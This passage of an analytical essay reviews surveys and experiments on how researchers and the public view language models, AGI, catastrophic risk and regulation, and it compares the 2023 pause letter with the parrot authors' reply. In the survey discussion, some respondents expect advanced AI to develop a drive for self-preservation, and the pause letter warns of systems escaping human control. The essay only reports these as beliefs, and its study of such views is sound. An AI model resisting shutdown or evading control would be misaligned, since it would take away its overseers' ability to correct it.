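### Ability and danger in the 2022 survey

The most detailed answers date from May and June 2022, before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. The survey was advertised on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference, and the analysis covered 327 researchers who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in three years. These respondents were about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and Americans were overrepresented.

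The respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51% agreeing that it could. While 57% thought recent work was a significant step towards AGI, only 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. At least about a fifth of respondents must therefore have seen progress towards AGI without finding such a catastrophe plausible. Government regulation of NLP systems had the support of 41%.

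People who thought models could understand language also tended to see progress towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match). But Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between questions on different topics, and the list doesn't pair understanding with either catastrophe or regulation. The weakest correlation listed is 0.28, so those two correlations can't be stronger than that. At 0.28, one answer would account for only about 8% of the variation in the other (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

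Michael and colleagues also looked for sets of correlated answers. In one set, people who believed that models can understand language tended to be enthusiastic about scale. In another, people who feared catastrophe tended to be pessimistic about the field, thinking for example that most NLP research is dubious science. In a third, people concerned about AGI also tended to worry about the carbon footprint of training, one of the parrot paper's main complaints. None of these sets explains more than 12% of the variation in the answers, so they describe individuals poorly. Still, they don't match the two camps that the expected pairing predicts. Women were less likely than men to think a text-only model could understand language (37% against 58%), but more likely than the average respondent to find catastrophe plausible (46%).

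### Tools and agents

A later survey seems to fit the expected pairing better. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field found two clusters of opinion.

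People in the "controllable tool" cluster thought future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer terms from safety research. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

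These clusters concern goals and control more than generalisation. Only 27% agreed with the statement closest to the proto-AGI view, that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, and Field's map of the strongest correlations does not link it to any other belief. Safety researchers rated the statement higher than academics did (3.57 against 2.40), but they made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people at most.

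Field suggests that some scepticism about risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 23% of the sample knew the term, so that 15% is three or four people. Most of the safety researchers also came from an AI safety fellowship, whose members are likely to know the vocabulary and to be worried. Recruiting them would create some link between familiarity and concern even if neither affected the other.

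The clusters also overlap. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Doubts about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and a fifth in companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

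Such doubts do not seem to make people complacent about precautions. According to a forum post by van der Weij, 77% prioritised systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. Of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 61% named regulation as a key strategy. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that a minority wanted to halt AGI research until there is a way to fully control such systems. The majority either opposed a halt or thought it would be unenforceable, and the second objection does not depend on how models work.

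These totals are suggestive at best. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and the totals don't show whether the people who doubted scaling were the ones who wanted regulation. Doubting that scale leads to AGI is also a much weaker position than the parrot view, because a model could generalise well and still fall short of AGI. The survey also came before the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

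*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field, and that answers change substantially with the wording of the question.

### What a correlation leaves open

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a view about models causes a recommendation. Someone might first become worried about AI and then take reports of its abilities more seriously. A person's job could also influence both their view and their recommendation. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers. The criteria of intelligence they most agreed on were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, and only 29% considered current language systems intelligent. The 16% whose research aimed at building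 intelligent systems were more likely to think so, but that view could have led them to their research aim or resulted from it.

Some people may also have agreed or disagreed with a statement because they associated it with a camp they liked or disliked, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

To find out whether one belief changes another, researchers have to change the first and see what happens to the second. Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random. One was by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and leading expert on AI risk, and another was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not discuss catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. But only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

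### Experiments with descriptions

Larger experiments have tested how descriptions of AI affect the public. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI. Some participants watched no video, and the rest watched one of three videos, each about five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

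The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine video, which explained how a model generates text and is closest to the parrot view, did not lower people's estimates of what models' "minds" can do. It made them feel more positive about language models (4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video). Trust was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), so a more human-like picture of AI did not make people trust it more.

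Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people, who also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

Emily Bender helped to run an experiment on a similar question, in which 954 people chose between pairs of invented products, such as two health apps (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*). One description in each pair used human-like terms for what the program did, such as "know" or "decide", and the other avoided them. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the one described in human-like terms 2,544 times (51%) and the other 2,441 times (49%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The wording seemed to matter for some products, such as personal assistants, but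 not overall.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the public's metaphors for AI and found that warm, human-like ones were associated with more trust. But men trusted AI more than women did, even though they described it in less human-like terms, so human-likeness can't fully explain trust.

### Does the parrot image weaken demand for regulation?

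In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), Kempt and Lavie argue that the parrot metaphor suited early language models but no longer fits those that reason in writing. They warn that people who think of models as parrots may underestimate them and become more vulnerable to their risks. They also say the metaphor "might dampen the demand for regulation or limitation of these models", but offer no data for this.

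The experiments above don't test the claim directly, because none of them used the parrot image or measured support for regulation. Their indirect evidence is mixed. People who saw the machine video felt more positive about language models, and people who like a product may see less need to restrict it. But those viewers also relied less on contradictory answers, which suggests that a mechanical description can make people less vulnerable. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines come closer, since they show that a description of AI's risks can change what people worry about. But worrying about catastrophe isn't the same as supporting a law, and the headlines described risks, not how models work. In September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still called for more research on whether human-like descriptions contribute to fears of catastrophe.

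Kempt and Lavie's claim also assumes that people who think a product is limited will think it needs less regulation. This is doubtful, since governments regulate even toys and ladders, which have no abilities, because faulty ones injure people. The parrot image might therefore reduce support for a pause in training while increasing support for labels on machine-written text or for liability when a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

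An experiment could check this by giving everyone the same facts about a model, comparing it to a parrot for one group and calling it an "early form of general intelligence" for another, and then asking about each policy separately. It would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation).

### People who don't fit

Russell is the clearest exception to the expected pairing. In a 2020 email, before the parrot paper came out, he wrote of "randomized parrots". Yet he has warned for years that a capable AI system with the wrong objective could be disastrous, and he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training. In 2025 he still thought the huge investments in scaling, without similar efforts to understand the results, were "misplaced", according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is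 a losing strategy*.

These positions are consistent because Russell's warning applies to any sufficiently capable system, whether or not it is a language model. One of Field's respondents likewise said the top misconception is that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

Bender and her co-authors, who want strong restrictions on AI companies, are exceptions too. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas is an exception in the other direction. In 2023 he co-wrote one essay arguing that AGI had already arrived and another calling AI's existential risk an illusion.

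A few well-known people's views prove that such combinations are possible, but can't establish how common they are. The gap between belief in AGI and fear of catastrophe in the 2022 survey suggests that at least one of the combinations isn't rare.

### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter cited the parrot paper in support of its warnings, and the paper's authors objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023).

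| Issue | Pause letter | Parrot authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Systems that rival human intelligence and could escape our control | Exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and concentrated power |
| Training | Pause for at least six months, by government order if necessary | Use regulation to change what companies build, not only how fast |
| Openness | Outside experts audit shared safety rules | Companies disclose their training data and model designs |
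| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of where material came from | Agree |
| Responsibility | Liability for harm caused by AI | Builders answer for what their products produce |
| Who decides | Not unelected technology leaders | Agree, but not academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money either |

The two sides therefore agreed on several policies but disagreed sharply about their purpose. Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. The letter asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, and Gebru and colleagues endorsed its proposal for watermarks.

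Gebru and colleagues' view of language models explains part of the disagreement. They called "powerful digital minds" imaginary, and a pause intended to prevent such minds makes little sense to someone who thinks they don't exist. But they could keep all their own demands even if they became convinced that models generalise. A company that hides its training data or underpays the people who filter its model's outputs is just as much at fault if the model generalises.

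Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also raised a practical objection, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Supporters of a pause could share that objection and ask for a better definition.

### Speed, trust and whose harms count

Expectations about how quickly AI will advance probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and this answer was strongly linked to other answers. A person who expects general abilities in 50 years can accept Russell's whole argument and still see no reason for a pause now.

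People also disagree about whether to trust AI companies, and distrust can lead to opposite conclusions. Gebru and colleagues blame the profit motive for the race to build larger models and regard talk of powerful minds as hype that helps sell them. Someone else may distrust the same companies and conclude that they will neglect safety on a system that really is dangerous. AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety notes that some researchers suspect companies of stressing extreme outcomes to divert attention from present harms, but it questions whether a company benefits from the idea that its product will end humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment boom and the fears, so the fears may not have caused the boom.

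Whose harms should come first is a moral question that experiments on language models can't settle. Gebru and colleagues want a say for immigrants subjected to automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering model outputs, and artists whose work companies have taken. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring present harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru and colleagues reject longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live far in the future. A longtermist could accept their whole account of present harms and still rank extinction above those harms, because it would also prevent all those future lives.

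These priorities can coexist. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) suggests caring about both near and distant risks, and about the connections between them. AAAI reports that 56% of those who answered its ethics questions wanted the two research communities to coordinate more. The two communities have already campaigned together against autonomous weapons.

### How to weigh a rare catastrophe

People who agree on the chance of a catastrophe can still disagree about how small a chance justifies an expensive precaution. One way to decide is to compare the cost of the precaution with its expected benefit:

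benefit of a pause = chance of catastrophe × harm × share of the risk that the pause removes.

Suppose a pause does 0.5 units of harm and a catastrophe would do 1,000. Anna thinks language models are mostly parrots and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, but she expects a pause to remove a tenth of the risk. She therefore expects it to prevent 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1 unit of harm, so she supports it. Ben thinks models are early AGI and puts the chance at 4%, but he expects companies to evade the pause, so that it removes only a hundredth of the risk. He therefore expects it to prevent 0.04 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.4 units of harm, so he opposes it, even though his estimate of the chance of catastrophe is four times Anna's.

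Many people reject this kind of calculation when the probabilities are guesses. Some want evidence of a specific danger before they accept any sacrifice, while others think no one has the right to risk everyone's lives, however small the chance of disaster. AAAI's chapter describes willingness to speculate about the future as a major historical divide among people concerned about AI. Two researchers on opposite sides of this divide could agree on exactly what a model has learned and still give a government opposite advice.
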